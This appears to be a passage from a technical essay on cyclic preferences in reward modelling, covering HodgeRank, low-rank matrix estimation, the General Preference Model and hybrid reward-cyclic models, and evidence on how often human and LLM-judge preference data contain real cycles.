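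Let s_ij = log[P(i≻j)/P(j≻i)] be the log-odds that response i beats response j. HodgeRank, the least-squares method that Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2011, splits them into a reward difference and a remainder:

s_ij = r_i − r_j + c_ij.

It chooses the rewards that make the sum of the squared remainders as small as possible. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, review the theory behind this split. When the data contain every pair with equal weight, the solution is

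r_i = (1/n) Σ_j s_ij,

where n is the number of responses and s_ii = 0. Each response's remainders then sum to zero, so the cyclic part gives no response an overall advantage.

Suppose the log-odds are 1.2 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.3 for C over A. A's reward is (1.2 − 0.3)/3 = 0.3, B's is −0.1 and C's is −0.2.

| Pair | Log-odds | Reward difference | Cyclic part | First response wins |
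|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 77% |
| B over C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 71% |
| C over A | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 57% |

Reward differences sum to zero around the loop, so the cyclic parts add up to the cycle sum, 2.4. A has the highest reward even though C beats A, because A's large win over B outweighs its narrow loss to C. The reward and cyclic parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the total. The cyclic part accounts for 1.92 of the total 2.34, or 82%.

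The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) gives slightly different rewards here, about 0.26 for A, −0.08 for B and −0.18 for C, because it matches win totals instead of average log-odds. Training on either set of rewards favours A. But the von Neumann winner of the full matrix puts about 38% of its probability on A, 13% on B and 48% on C, so C is the most common response despite having the lowest reward.

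The split also depends on the weights. If annotators compare C with A a tenth as often as the other pairs and the least-squares fit is weighted by those frequencies, the remainders become 0.2, 0.2 and 2.0. They still add up to 2.4, but A's lead over C grows from 0.5 to 1.7. Splitting the log-odds with equal weights removes this dependence on comparison frequency but gives noisier results, like the reweighted MLE described earlier.

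If annotators never compare C with A, rewards fit the other two pairs exactly, so the estimated cyclic part is zero whatever the true cycle sum is.

Loops of more than three items can reveal part of a cycle. Suppose annotators compare A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, but not A with C or B with D. If the log-odds around this square have a nonzero sum, no reward fits them. In Hodge theory, this inconsistency belongs to a third, "harmonic" part, because the compared pairs contain no triangle. The data don't determine how the inconsistency divides between the triangles ABC and ACD, since both include the missing comparison of A with C.

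Preferences can have a nonzero cyclic part even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2024, revised 2026) show this in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* by adding a cycle of strength β to three items, A, B and C, whose rewards decrease in steps of α. A then leads B by α + β, B leads C by α + β, and A leads C by 2α − β. The majority preferences form a cycle only when β is more than twice α.

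### Why models of individual responses are hard to fit

HodgeRank's cyclic part has a separate number for every pair, so it can't predict comparisons that nobody has made. A model that describes each response with a few parameters can, but *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that no such model can both represent a cycle and have a concave log-likelihood. The Bradley–Terry model is easy to fit because its log-likelihood is concave, so an algorithm that keeps increasing it can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one.

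A short version of the proof is by contradiction. Let f(a, b) be the probability that a response with parameters a beats one with parameters b, and suppose log f is concave. If A, B and C form a cycle, then f(a, b), f(b, c) and f(c, a) are all above 1/2. The average of (a, b), (b, c) and (c, a) is (m, m), where m = (a + b + c)/3, because each response appears once in each position. Since log f is concave, f(m, m) is at least the geometric mean of the three probabilities, so it is also above 1/2. But f(m, m) is the probability that a response beats a copy of itself, which must be 1/2, so the cycle cannot exist.

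Makhijani and Ugander also assume that shifting or rescaling all the parameters leaves the probabilities unchanged. The rescaling assumption would exclude the Bradley–Terry model, but the argument above doesn't depend on either assumption.

The theorem also covers models in which cycles come from unequal noise. Efron's dice are an example. The first die has four 4s and two 0s, the second has only 3s, the third has two 6s and four 2s, and the fourth has three 5s and three 1s. Each die beats the next with probability 2/3, as the fourth does the first. A model that learned the average and spread of each response's noisy utility could represent such cycles, but its log-likelihood would not be concave.

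Makhijani and Ugander accept this drawback and propose a majority-vote model. Each response has an odd number of attributes, and one response beats another by winning a majority of the noisy comparisons on individual attributes. With three attributes, the model can reproduce any preference probabilities among three responses.

### Estimating the matrix instead of the responses

The obstacle disappears if the parameters are the log-odds themselves, because the log-likelihood is concave in each s_ij. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, use this to obtain a convex problem that allows cycles. They choose the matrix S of log-odds that maximises

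Σ_{i<j} [y_ij log σ(s_ij) + y_ji log σ(−s_ij)],

where y_ij is the number of times i beat j, subject to s_ij = −s_ji and a limit on the nuclear norm of S. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values. It is small when a few patterns explain most of the matrix, so the limit lets the method infer some pairs from others. Without it, each estimate would depend only on that pair's own comparisons.

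Let nC be the limit on the nuclear norm, and let p be the comparison rate, the chance that each of a fixed number of possible comparisons of a pair takes place. With high probability, the mean squared error of the estimated preference probabilities is at most a constant times

C / √(np).

Lee and Chen prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor over all matrices within the limit. They require p to be at least of order log(n)/n, which is roughly the rate at which a random comparison graph becomes connected. They also require all pairs to have similar rates.

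With 1,000 responses and at most one comparison per pair, p = log(n)/n gives about 3,450 of the 499,500 possible comparisons. At this minimum rate, the error bound shrinks only as 1/√(log n), so a connected graph is far from enough for an accurate matrix. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons.

The average error can also be small when the errors about one response are large. If the estimates were off by 0.5 in every comparison with one of 1,000 responses, the mean squared error would be only 0.0005. If that response were the Condorcet winner, the policy could miss it entirely. Lee and Chen note that the errors in individual entries can be bounded if the matrix has exactly low rank and one adds a refinement step.

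The method returns a preference matrix, which a developer can use to solve for a von Neumann winner. Since cyclic preferences don't define a global ranking, Lee and Chen score each response by its average strength within a chosen set, much like a Borda score. They prove that these scores identify the top k responses when the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th scores is large enough.

In the running cycle, the low-rank assumption can't recover the missing C–A pair. With three responses, the nuclear norm is

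2√(s_AB² + s_BC² + s_CA²),

which is smallest when the missing log-odds are zero. If the limit is just large enough to fit the two known pairs, the estimate is that A and C tie, which is closer to the truth than the Bradley–Terry prediction but still wrong.

A fourth response can help, if we assume that the matrix has rank two. This assumption is stricter than Lee and Chen's limit. It holds for any Bradley–Terry matrix and for any matrix with three responses, cyclic or not. For four responses it implies

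s_AC = (s_AB s_CD + s_AD s_BC) / s_BD,

as long as B and D don't tie. Suppose A beats D with probability 2/3, D beats B with probability 2/3, and C ties with D. The formula then gives s_AC = −log 2, so C beats A with probability 2/3, which is correct. But the five observed pairs can't test the assumption, because some matrix of rank four fits them with any value for the sixth.

### The General Preference Model

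For language models, the number of possible responses is practically unlimited, so a network has to compute the parameters from the text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model (GPM), which turns each response into a vector, or embedding, with 2k coordinates. In two dimensions, if response i has the vector (x_i, y_i), its score against j is

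s_ij = x_i y_j − y_i x_j.

Swapping i and j reverses the sign of s_ij, so the two preference probabilities add up to one. In higher dimensions, the model sums these scores over k pairs of coordinates. Setting every y_i to 1 gives s_ij = x_i − x_j, so the Bradley–Terry model is a special case.

The score is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from i to j, so response i beats j when j lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from i. Three vectors of equal length, about 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart reproduce the running cycle exactly, because the squared length times sin 120° is log 2.

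The network that produces the vectors is a language model with an extra output layer. It rescales every vector to length one, and a second layer uses only the prompt to compute a weight for each pair of coordinates. Comparing 64 responses takes 64 passes through the network and a small amount of arithmetic. A preference model that takes two responses together as input, such as Ye and colleagues' model, needs at least 2,016 passes to compare every pair. The GPM can represent any preference matrix if the vectors have enough coordinates, but the number required grows with the number of responses.

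Like other models of individual responses, the GPM has a non-concave log-likelihood. In the running cycle, if all three vectors are the same, every prediction is 1/2 and the gradient is zero, although a better fit exists. Random starting values avoid this point, but there is no general guarantee that training finds the best fit.

Missing pairs are also a problem because the observed pairs may not determine the missing preference. Suppose the three vectors have length 0.89 and the data contain only A–B and B–C, each with a win probability of 2/3. Angles of 60 degrees between neighbouring responses fit these pairs exactly, and so do angles of 120 degrees. With the smaller angles, A beats C with probability 2/3, but with the larger ones, C beats A with the same probability. A trained network's prediction would depend on similar responses elsewhere in its data.

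Zhang and colleagues compared the GPM with a Bradley–Terry model on four artificial datasets, each with a cycle built from ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Both models were versions of Gemma-2B-it, a language model with 2 billion parameters. The GPM predicted 100% of the test comparisons correctly in all four, while the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy was 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. A reward can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so three of these results are close to the maximum of 66.7%. The test pairs differed from the training pairs but came from the same dataset, so the result mainly shows that the GPM can represent cycles.

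On RewardBench, the GPM averaged 82.3% with Gemma-2B-it, against 74.9% for the Bradley–Terry model. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model, the difference was much smaller, 91.9% against 90.6%. The GPM scores are the best of four embedding sizes. The benchmark also doesn't require cyclic preferences, so the gains may come from the more flexible output layer.

Zhang and colleagues propose training a policy with general preference optimisation (GPO). It samples several responses to a prompt, computes each one's average log-odds against the sample and raises the probability of those with high averages. In theory, the policy averaged over all rounds approaches the equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are log-odds. In the triangle with log-odds 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C are 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5.

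They compared GPO with SPPO, a self-play method by Wu and colleagues that uses win rates. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges a model's responses against those of a reference model. Across two methods, two sizes of preference model and three rounds of training, the GPM produced a higher raw win rate than the Bradley–Terry model in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points. But after a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, it did worse in 10 of the 12. In the third round of GPO with the smaller preference models, for example, the GPM led by 48.3% to 44.2% before the correction and trailed by 37.7% to 42.2% after it. Responses from the model trained with the GPM were also 20% longer. These results don't establish that modelling cycles improved the responses.

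### Adding a separate reward

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a GPM with two coordinates can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats all its members. For one response to beat all the others, their vectors must lie within half a turn of its vector, in the same direction, and responses confined to half a turn can't form a cycle. Two coordinates therefore can't represent the four-response example from the first section, where a Condorcet winner beats a cycle of three. More coordinates can, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of coordinates, some larger cycle can't be represented together with a winner.

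Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds a Bradley–Terry reward to the GPM's score:

s_ij = r_i − r_j + v_iᵀWv_j,

where v_i is the embedding of response i and W is a matrix with Wᵀ = −W. One network produces the reward and the embedding, and training maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices. Because the embeddings have length one, the cyclic term is bounded, and a large enough reward puts a response above any cycle. In practice, the network also limits the size of the reward to keep training stable, so this only works if the limit is high enough.

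HRC resembles the HodgeRank split, but its two terms separate rewards from cycles only if the embeddings average to zero. Otherwise the second term contains part of the reward. If m is the average embedding, then

v_iᵀWv_j = (v_i − m)ᵀW(v_j − m) + v_iᵀWm − v_jᵀWm,

and the last two terms are a reward difference. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length one. One could correct this after training by moving v_iᵀWm into the reward, using the average over responses to the same prompt. The predictions would stay the same, but the size of the cyclic term would be easier to interpret.

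In a synthetic test with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beats all three, HRC identified the winner sooner than the four-dimensional GPM and reached a higher final accuracy. The two-dimensional GPM failed to learn the cycle. Huang and colleagues then trained all three kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the task is mostly to pick the best of four responses.

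| Average accuracy (%) | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| GPM, 2 dimensions | 55.3 | 70.1 |
| GPM, 4 dimensions | 56.4 | 69.7 |
| HRC, 2 dimensions plus reward | 57.6 | 71.0 |
| HRC, 4 dimensions plus reward | 57.1 | 70.7 |

The GPM's large lead on the original RewardBench almost disappears here. HRC beats the best alternative by 1.2 points with Gemma and 0.9 with Llama, but changing its design shifts the scores by similar amounts. The best Llama result, 71.3%, came from a version that did not fix the length of the embeddings. Huang and colleagues emphasise HRC's results on questions with several equally good answers, where it scored 74.5% with Llama against 73.5% for the alternatives. The scores in that category are consistent with 102 questions, which would make the difference a single question.

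Huang and colleagues train the policy with a modified SPPO in which the preferences change each round. In round t, they multiply the reward difference by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − λ/√t. With λ = 1, the cyclic term has zero weight in the first round, and by the third round the weights are 1.58 for the reward difference and 0.42 for the cyclic term. If training continued, both weights would approach 1, and the average policy would approach the von Neumann winner of the fitted preferences.

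After three rounds with the Gemma preference model, this method reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 43.0% for HRC with ordinary SPPO. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, it won 46.8% of comparisons, while SPPO won 42.1% with the GPM and 40.9% with the Bradley–Terry model. With a 9-billion-parameter policy, its best AlpacaEval result was 52.2%, compared with 48.8% for SPPO with the Bradley–Terry model. Unlike the GPM's gains, these remain after the length correction. But training never used the full cyclic term, so part of the improvement over ordinary SPPO may come from giving the reward more weight.

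### Sparse cycles and uncertainty

For a small, fixed set of responses, statistical models can separate rewards from cycles with stronger guarantees. Singh and Davidov look for the smallest set of three-way cycles that explains the cyclic part. This is hard because cycles overlap. Ten responses contain 120 three-way cycles, but the cyclic part has only 36 free parameters, so many combinations of cycles describe the same preferences. With four responses A, B, C and D, the cycle through B, C and D equals a combination of the three cycles that pass through A.

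Their procedure first estimates the cyclic part for each pair and tests whether it differs from zero. It then checks whether rewards alone fit the data. If they don't, it adds the triangles in which all three pairs have a significant cyclic part, then those with two such pairs, then those with one, stopping as soon as the model fits. As the number of comparisons per pair grows, the probability that the selected triangles can reproduce the true cyclic part approaches one. Recovering exactly the right triangles requires that no two of them share more than one response, and that the tests become stricter as the data grow without losing the power to detect real cycles.

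These guarantees require comparisons of every pair, with numerical outcomes such as ratings of how much better one response is than the other. Most preference datasets record only which response won. The fitted model gives a reward ranking and lists the cycles that contradict it, so a developer could see which responses the ranking misrepresents.

Okahara and colleagues model wins and losses directly. In their Bayesian model, the log-odds for each pair is the sum of a reward difference, a cyclic part and the effect of known differences between the two responses, such as their length. The cyclic part has a "horseshoe" prior, which pulls most components close to zero but allows a few to be large. The model can therefore approach the Bradley–Terry model when the data show no sign of cycles. Each draw from the posterior is a complete preference matrix, so the share of draws without a majority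 cycle estimates the probability that the preferences are transitive.

The model sorts the responses into ordered blocks rather than a full ranking. It places one block above another only if each response in the first probably beats each response in the second, with a threshold that controls the expected share of wrong claims. With enough data and no ties, the first block is the top cycle. If D loses to A, B and C in the running example, the model puts A, B and C in one block above D. A separate graph shows every preference the data support, including those that form the cycle.

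The model also estimates preferences for pairs that annotators never compared, but Okahara and colleagues warn that this is extrapolation. In the running cycle without C–A comparisons, the prior gives higher probability to small cyclic terms, which would pull the estimate towards the Bradley–Terry prediction that A beats C. In their simulations, known differences between the items reduced the errors caused by missing pairs, but the cyclic part of an unobserved pair still could not be identified from the data alone.

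### An exact ranking for rank-two preferences

Sometimes a developer needs a single ranking even though the preferences contain cycles, for example to publish a leaderboard. They can choose the ranking that maximises the product of P(i≻j) over all pairs in which i is above j, which is equivalent to maximising the sum of the log-odds s_ij over those pairs. The general problem is NP-hard, but *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) gives an exact solution when the matrix of log-odds has rank two.

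In that case, each response has a two-dimensional vector that gives the log-odds by the same formula as in the two-dimensional GPM. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Add one extra vector that makes the sum of all the vectors zero.
2. Sort the vectors anticlockwise by direction.
3. Start just after the extra vector and read off the responses in order.

Placing the vectors end to end in any order traces a closed polygon, and the sum to be maximised is twice its signed area. The area is largest when the edges turn steadily in one direction, which sorting the vectors by angle achieves. With n responses, the sort takes on the order of n log n steps once the vectors are known.

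In the triangle with log-odds 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the vectors (0, 1), (−1.2, 0) and (0.3, −0.75) represent A, B and C, and the extra vector is (0.9, −0.25). The algorithm returns the ranking A, B, C, with a total of 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.8. This ranking contradicts only the narrow majority for C over A, and it is about 1.8 times as likely as the second-best ranking, C, A, B, which has a total of 0.6. In the symmetric running cycle, the extra vector is zero and the three best rankings tie, as before.

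The result can differ from a ranking by rewards. In a four-response example from Liu and colleagues, their method ranks the responses C, A, B, D. HodgeRank's rewards put D above B, although B beats D, and a method that counts only majorities ranks them A, B, D, C.

If the true matrix doesn't have rank two, one can still apply the algorithm to the closest rank-two matrix. The loss in log-likelihood is then at most the sum, over pairs, of the absolute differences between the two matrices. The ranking stays optimal as long as this sum is smaller than the gap in log-likelihood between the best and second-best rankings of the rank-two matrix. The gap is 0.6 in the triangle above.

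Liu and colleagues tested this on 3,600 small sets of judgements. In each set, a language-model judge had scored seven systems on five questions. The closest rank-two matrices captured 89% of the squared log-odds. In the 1,249 sets with a majority cycle, the method fell short of the best possible ranking by 44% less than Borda counting did. But the rank-two matrix still contained a cycle in only 103 of these sets, so most of the improvement did not come from representing cycles. In sets without a cycle, counting how many opponents each system beats did better. Liu and colleagues also evaluated each ranking on the comparisons used to compute it, so the test doesn't show how well the rankings would predict new judgements.

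The exact method requires a log-odds value for every pair, because the polygon argument fails if some are missing. When values are missing, one option is to fit a two-dimensional GPM to the available comparisons and apply the method to its predictions, which always have rank two. The resulting order would be optimal for the fitted model, but any error in its prediction for a missing pair would carry over into the ranking. The exact method doesn't apply to HRC's predictions, because they generally have rank four even with two-dimensional embeddings.

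## How often preference data contain real cycles

The failures in the previous sections are most serious when preferences contain a real cycle, one that more data would confirm. Real cycles are hard to identify because people and language models also contradict themselves by chance.

### Cycles in people's choices

In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. X is better than Y on two of the three attributes, Y is better than Z on two, and Z is better than X on two. Seventeen students (27%) made choices that formed a cycle.

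The 27% alone is little evidence of real cycles, because students answering at random would choose in a cycle 25% of the time (three coin tosses have eight possible results, and two of them are cycles). But those two cycles run in opposite directions, and all 17 students followed the one that comes from counting attributes. If they had been equally likely to follow either cycle, the probability of all 17 following that one would be about 1 in 131,000. The group's majority preferences also formed a cycle, which disappears when these 17 students are left out.

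In a 1969 experiment, the psychologist Amos Tversky used five gambles whose prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Neighbouring gambles had nearly the same chance of winning, so people could decide by the prize, but the difference in chances between the first and last gambles was too large to ignore. Tversky selected eight of 18 students whose earlier answers suggested this pattern, and each chose 20 times between each pair of gambles. Most of the eight chose in cycles, but because he had selected them for this pattern, the result doesn't show how common cycles are.

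Later researchers disputed even these cases. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data with a corrected test and found a significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight students. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that most such data could also come from a person who has a consistent ranking at any given moment but switches between rankings over time.

This explanation has a testable limit. Any ranking contains one or two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, but never all three. For any mixture of rankings, therefore,

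1 ≤ P(A≻B) + P(B≻C) + P(C≻A) ≤ 2.

In the running cycle the sum is exactly 2, the largest sum a mixture of rankings can produce. If A's chance of beating B rises to 0.9, the sum is 2.23, and at least some individual judgements must be cyclic. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. A model's repeated choices can form a cycle even though each choice follows one of several coherent orderings.

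Cycles are common when people make many difficult comparisons. In *A Bayesian Mallows Approach to Non-Transitive Pair Comparison Data* (2017), Crispino, Arjas and colleagues asked 46 listeners which of two synthesised sounds more strongly suggested human movement. Each listener heard 30 of the 66 possible pairs of 12 sounds, and 37 listeners (80%) gave answers that contained at least one cycle.

The 80% figure is consistent with a low rate of cycles per set of three sounds. On average, a listener's 30 pairs included all three comparisons for about 20 such sets. If each set had an independent 8% chance of forming a cycle, 80% of listeners would have at least one. Crispino and colleagues assume that every listener has a true ranking and model the contradictions as mistakes. This assumption can't be tested with their data, because no listener judged the same pair twice.

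### Why counting cycles misleads

Suppose a dataset has one independent label for each pair among three responses. If p, q and r are the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, the labels form a cycle with probability

pq(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − q)r.

If each pair among three equally good responses is labeled once, the labels form a cycle with probability 1/4. In a Bradley–Terry population where A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.6 each, A beats C with probability 0.69. One label per pair then produces a cycle 22% of the time, even though the population's preferences contain none.

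The table gives the probability that the majority preferences across pairs form a cycle. Collecting more labels per pair lowers this probability, unless the responses are exactly tied.

| Labels per pair | Three equal responses | Bradley–Terry (0.6, 0.6, 0.69) | Running cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 22% | 33% |
| 3 | 25% | 19% | 42% |
| 9 | 25% | 12% | 63% |
| 25 | 25% | 4% | 88% |

With single labels, a real cycle thus produces cyclic labels only slightly more often than complete indifference does. The direction of the cycles is more informative. The two terms in the formula are the probabilities of a cycle in each direction, and their ratio is e^C, where C is the cycle sum. Under Bradley–Terry the ratio is 1, so both directions are equally common. In the running cycle it is 8. Comparing directions across many prompts requires a consistent rule for choosing which response is A, for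 example by length or by the model that wrote it.

In a Bradley–Terry population, at most 25% of such triples can be cyclic. A higher rate would rule out the model but wouldn't prove that the majority preferences form a cycle. For example, if A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C 51% of the time, 49% of label triples are cyclic, although the majority order is A, B, C.

The number of responses also affects how often cycles appear. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated judges who followed a true ranking but got each comparison wrong with probability 0.1. With 8 to 12 responses, 94.7% of the simulated datasets contained a cycle.

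Cycles caused by sampling noise disappear with enough data. In *Game Arena* (2026), eight language models played the social deduction game Werewolf. Samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, while the full set of 31,472 games contained none. Although these are game results, sampling noise affects preference data in the same way.

Searching through many combinations also makes cycles easier to find. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares language models in pairs by majority vote over three performance metrics, such as accuracy and running time. It finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of knowledge. But the search covers every choice of three metrics from six and every three models with complete data, so we can infer little from this count about how often a given triple of models is cyclic.

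### Testing for a real cycle

With m labels per pair, one can estimate the cycle sum from the observed log-odds and compare it with its standard error,

√[Σ 1/(m P(i≻j) P(j≻i))],

where the sum runs over the three pairs. For the running cycle, about 25 labels per pair are enough to detect a nonzero cycle sum 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. If each response beats the next with probability 0.55, it takes about 260.

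A nonzero cycle sum rules out Bradley–Terry, but the majorities may still be transitive. Establishing a majority cycle requires showing that all three preference probabilities around the cycle exceed 1/2. If each is tested one-sided at the 5% level, detecting the running cycle with 80% probability takes about 80 labels per pair, and detecting the weaker one takes about 960. If the three responses were equally good, the tests would falsely indicate a cycle in only about one in 4,000 samples.

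Repeating comparisons removes random error but not systematic error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) finds that annotators' inconsistencies in two datasets are biased in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful. The way questions are asked could therefore produce the same cycle repeatedly, even if the cycle doesn't reflect what people value.

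### When a theorem makes cycles almost certain

Liu and colleagues prove that majority cycles become almost unavoidable as the number of responses n grows. With at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. Each labeller draws a strict ranking independently. In one version of the theorem, every ranking is equally likely. In the other, labellers follow the Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top down and picks each next response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, and the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of labellers.

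The rate is exponential because the responses can be divided into separate groups of three, each with an independent chance of a cycle. In both versions, a labeller's order within one group doesn't depend on their order within the others. With three labellers and equally likely rankings, the chance of a cycle is 1/18 per group, so with 99 responses, the probability that at least one of the 33 groups has a cycle is 85%.

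But these cycles come from having few labellers. In the Luce model, response i ranks above response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), where λ_i is the weight of response i. This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward log λ_i, so the population's preferences have no cycle. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, the majority cycles disappear as the number of labellers grows. The theorem instead fixes the number of labellers and adds responses.

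Liu and colleagues also prove that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as n grows. With three labellers, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n, and with a large odd number of labellers it falls almost as fast as 1/n. Here too, the full population would choose the response with the highest weight.

Annotators with random rankings would agree on only half of all pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, reports agreement rates for human annotation of 81% on objective tasks and 76% on subjective ones. These rates are evidence against equally likely rankings, but not against the Luce version, which allows some responses to be much better than others. If the weights in that version stay between fixed limits, adding responses eventually makes many of the weights almost equal. A language model's paraphrases may well be like this, but a cycle among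 near-equal responses does little harm, since each is about as good as the others.

Agreement among annotators also limits cycles in the population itself. If more than half of the annotators share a ranking, a majority cycle is impossible. Liu and colleagues simulated random shares for the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% of these mixtures were cyclic. This is not an estimate for real annotators, whose level of agreement may differ.

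### Measured rates in language-model judges

There are more measurements for language-model judges than for people, because it costs less to have a model compare every pair. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two judges on AlpacaEval, with three models answering each instruction. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three judges on questions that call for long answers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues used RewardBench 2, with four responses to each prompt, and called the share of prompts with a cycle the Cycle Incidence Rate.

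| Judge | Responses compared | Share with a cycle | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | 4.0–8.5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | 20.9–22.9% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 4.7% | At least 25% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 3 | 12.2% | At least 25% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 3 | 15.3% | At least 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 8.2% | 62.5% |

The rates are not directly comparable. Jahan and colleagues include triples they class as untestable in their total, and leaving these out would raise their rates. The last two rows count cycles among four responses. Each set of four contains four triples, and without ties a cycle makes one or two of them cyclic, so these rows correspond to roughly 1% to 4% of triples.

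Every rate in the table is below what coin tosses would produce, so all of them are consistent with a Bradley–Terry judge that makes random errors. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the main cause of cycles is position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Reversing the order of the responses changed at least one of its three preferences for over 96% of instructions. A judge that always chose the first response would form cycles 25% of the time if the order were random.

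GPT-4-Turbo's preferences also contained more cycles when its position bias was stronger, and cycles were most common when the three models being compared were similar in quality. Xu and colleagues reduced the number of cycles by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Some cycles remained even when the order didn't change any preference, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles.

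A judge can also have a low cycle rate because it often declares ties. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, Liu, Zhang and colleagues found rates between 2.3% and 6.7%, depending on the prompt. The prompt with the fewest cycles also had the lowest accuracy, 76.8% compared with 85.7% for the prompt with the most. They attribute this to cautious prompts producing more ties, which leave fewer preferences that could form a cycle.

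Their paper assumes that cycles are mostly random errors and proposes removing the judgements that cause them before training. A model trained this way scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard, compared with 51.6% for one trained with the cycles left in. Each figure varied by about one point between runs. The small gain suggests that these cycles did little damage in training, but it doesn't show that they were errors. The authors acknowledge that responses with different strengths can produce genuine cycles, which their method would wrongly remove.

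### What human preference datasets can show

The largest collections of human votes can't show cycles between responses to the same prompt. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how visitors to Chatbot Arena see only two answers to each prompt. Researchers can therefore look only for cycles between models, averaged over prompts.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested Bradley–Terry on 1.8 million votes. Under Bradley–Terry, two models' results against shared opponents determine how often one should beat the other. This prediction was accurate for unrelated models, but the stronger of two related models tended to win more often than predicted. Its log-odds of winning were 1.37 times the predicted value between two versions of the same model, and 1.26 times between two sizes of the same generation. For example, Llama 3 70B won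 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, although results against other models implied 60.3%.

In log-odds the difference is 0.19, which is the average cycle sum over loops through the shared opponents, compared with 2.08 in the running cycle. Bakshi and colleagues propose a correction that multiplies each score difference by a positive number, so the model with the higher score still wins and no majority cycle can arise. The leaderboard order barely changed, and models that allow cycles predicted new votes almost no better. This is good evidence that Bradley–Terry is slightly wrong in Chatbot Arena and that cycles between whole models explain at most a small part of the error.

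The absence of cycles between whole models is weaker evidence about single prompts, because cycles in opposite directions cancel when preferences are averaged across prompts. When Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo each pair in both orders, they found no cycle between whole models, but its preferences were still cyclic on 4% to 8.5% of instructions in the triples they tested.

Other datasets exclude cycles by design. Much of the 1.3 million-comparison dataset that Jahan and colleagues assembled comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score. These labels all follow the order of the scores, so they can't form a cycle, even if readers' own choices between the comments would. Splitting one annotator's ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, can't produce a cycle either. The cyclic test data for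 the models in the previous section don't show how often cycles occur in real preferences, because researchers such as Huang and colleagues constructed the cycles.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* states that human preferences are often intransitive, but it gives no rate. No one seems to have published the share of prompts for which human annotators' majority preferences among language-model responses form a cycle. Measuring this share would be affordable. At 80 labels per pair, a study of 100 randomly chosen prompts with three responses each would need 24,000 labels, just over 1% of the number of votes that Bakshi and colleagues analysed. The study would reliably detect cycles as strong as the running example, but would miss most weaker ones.
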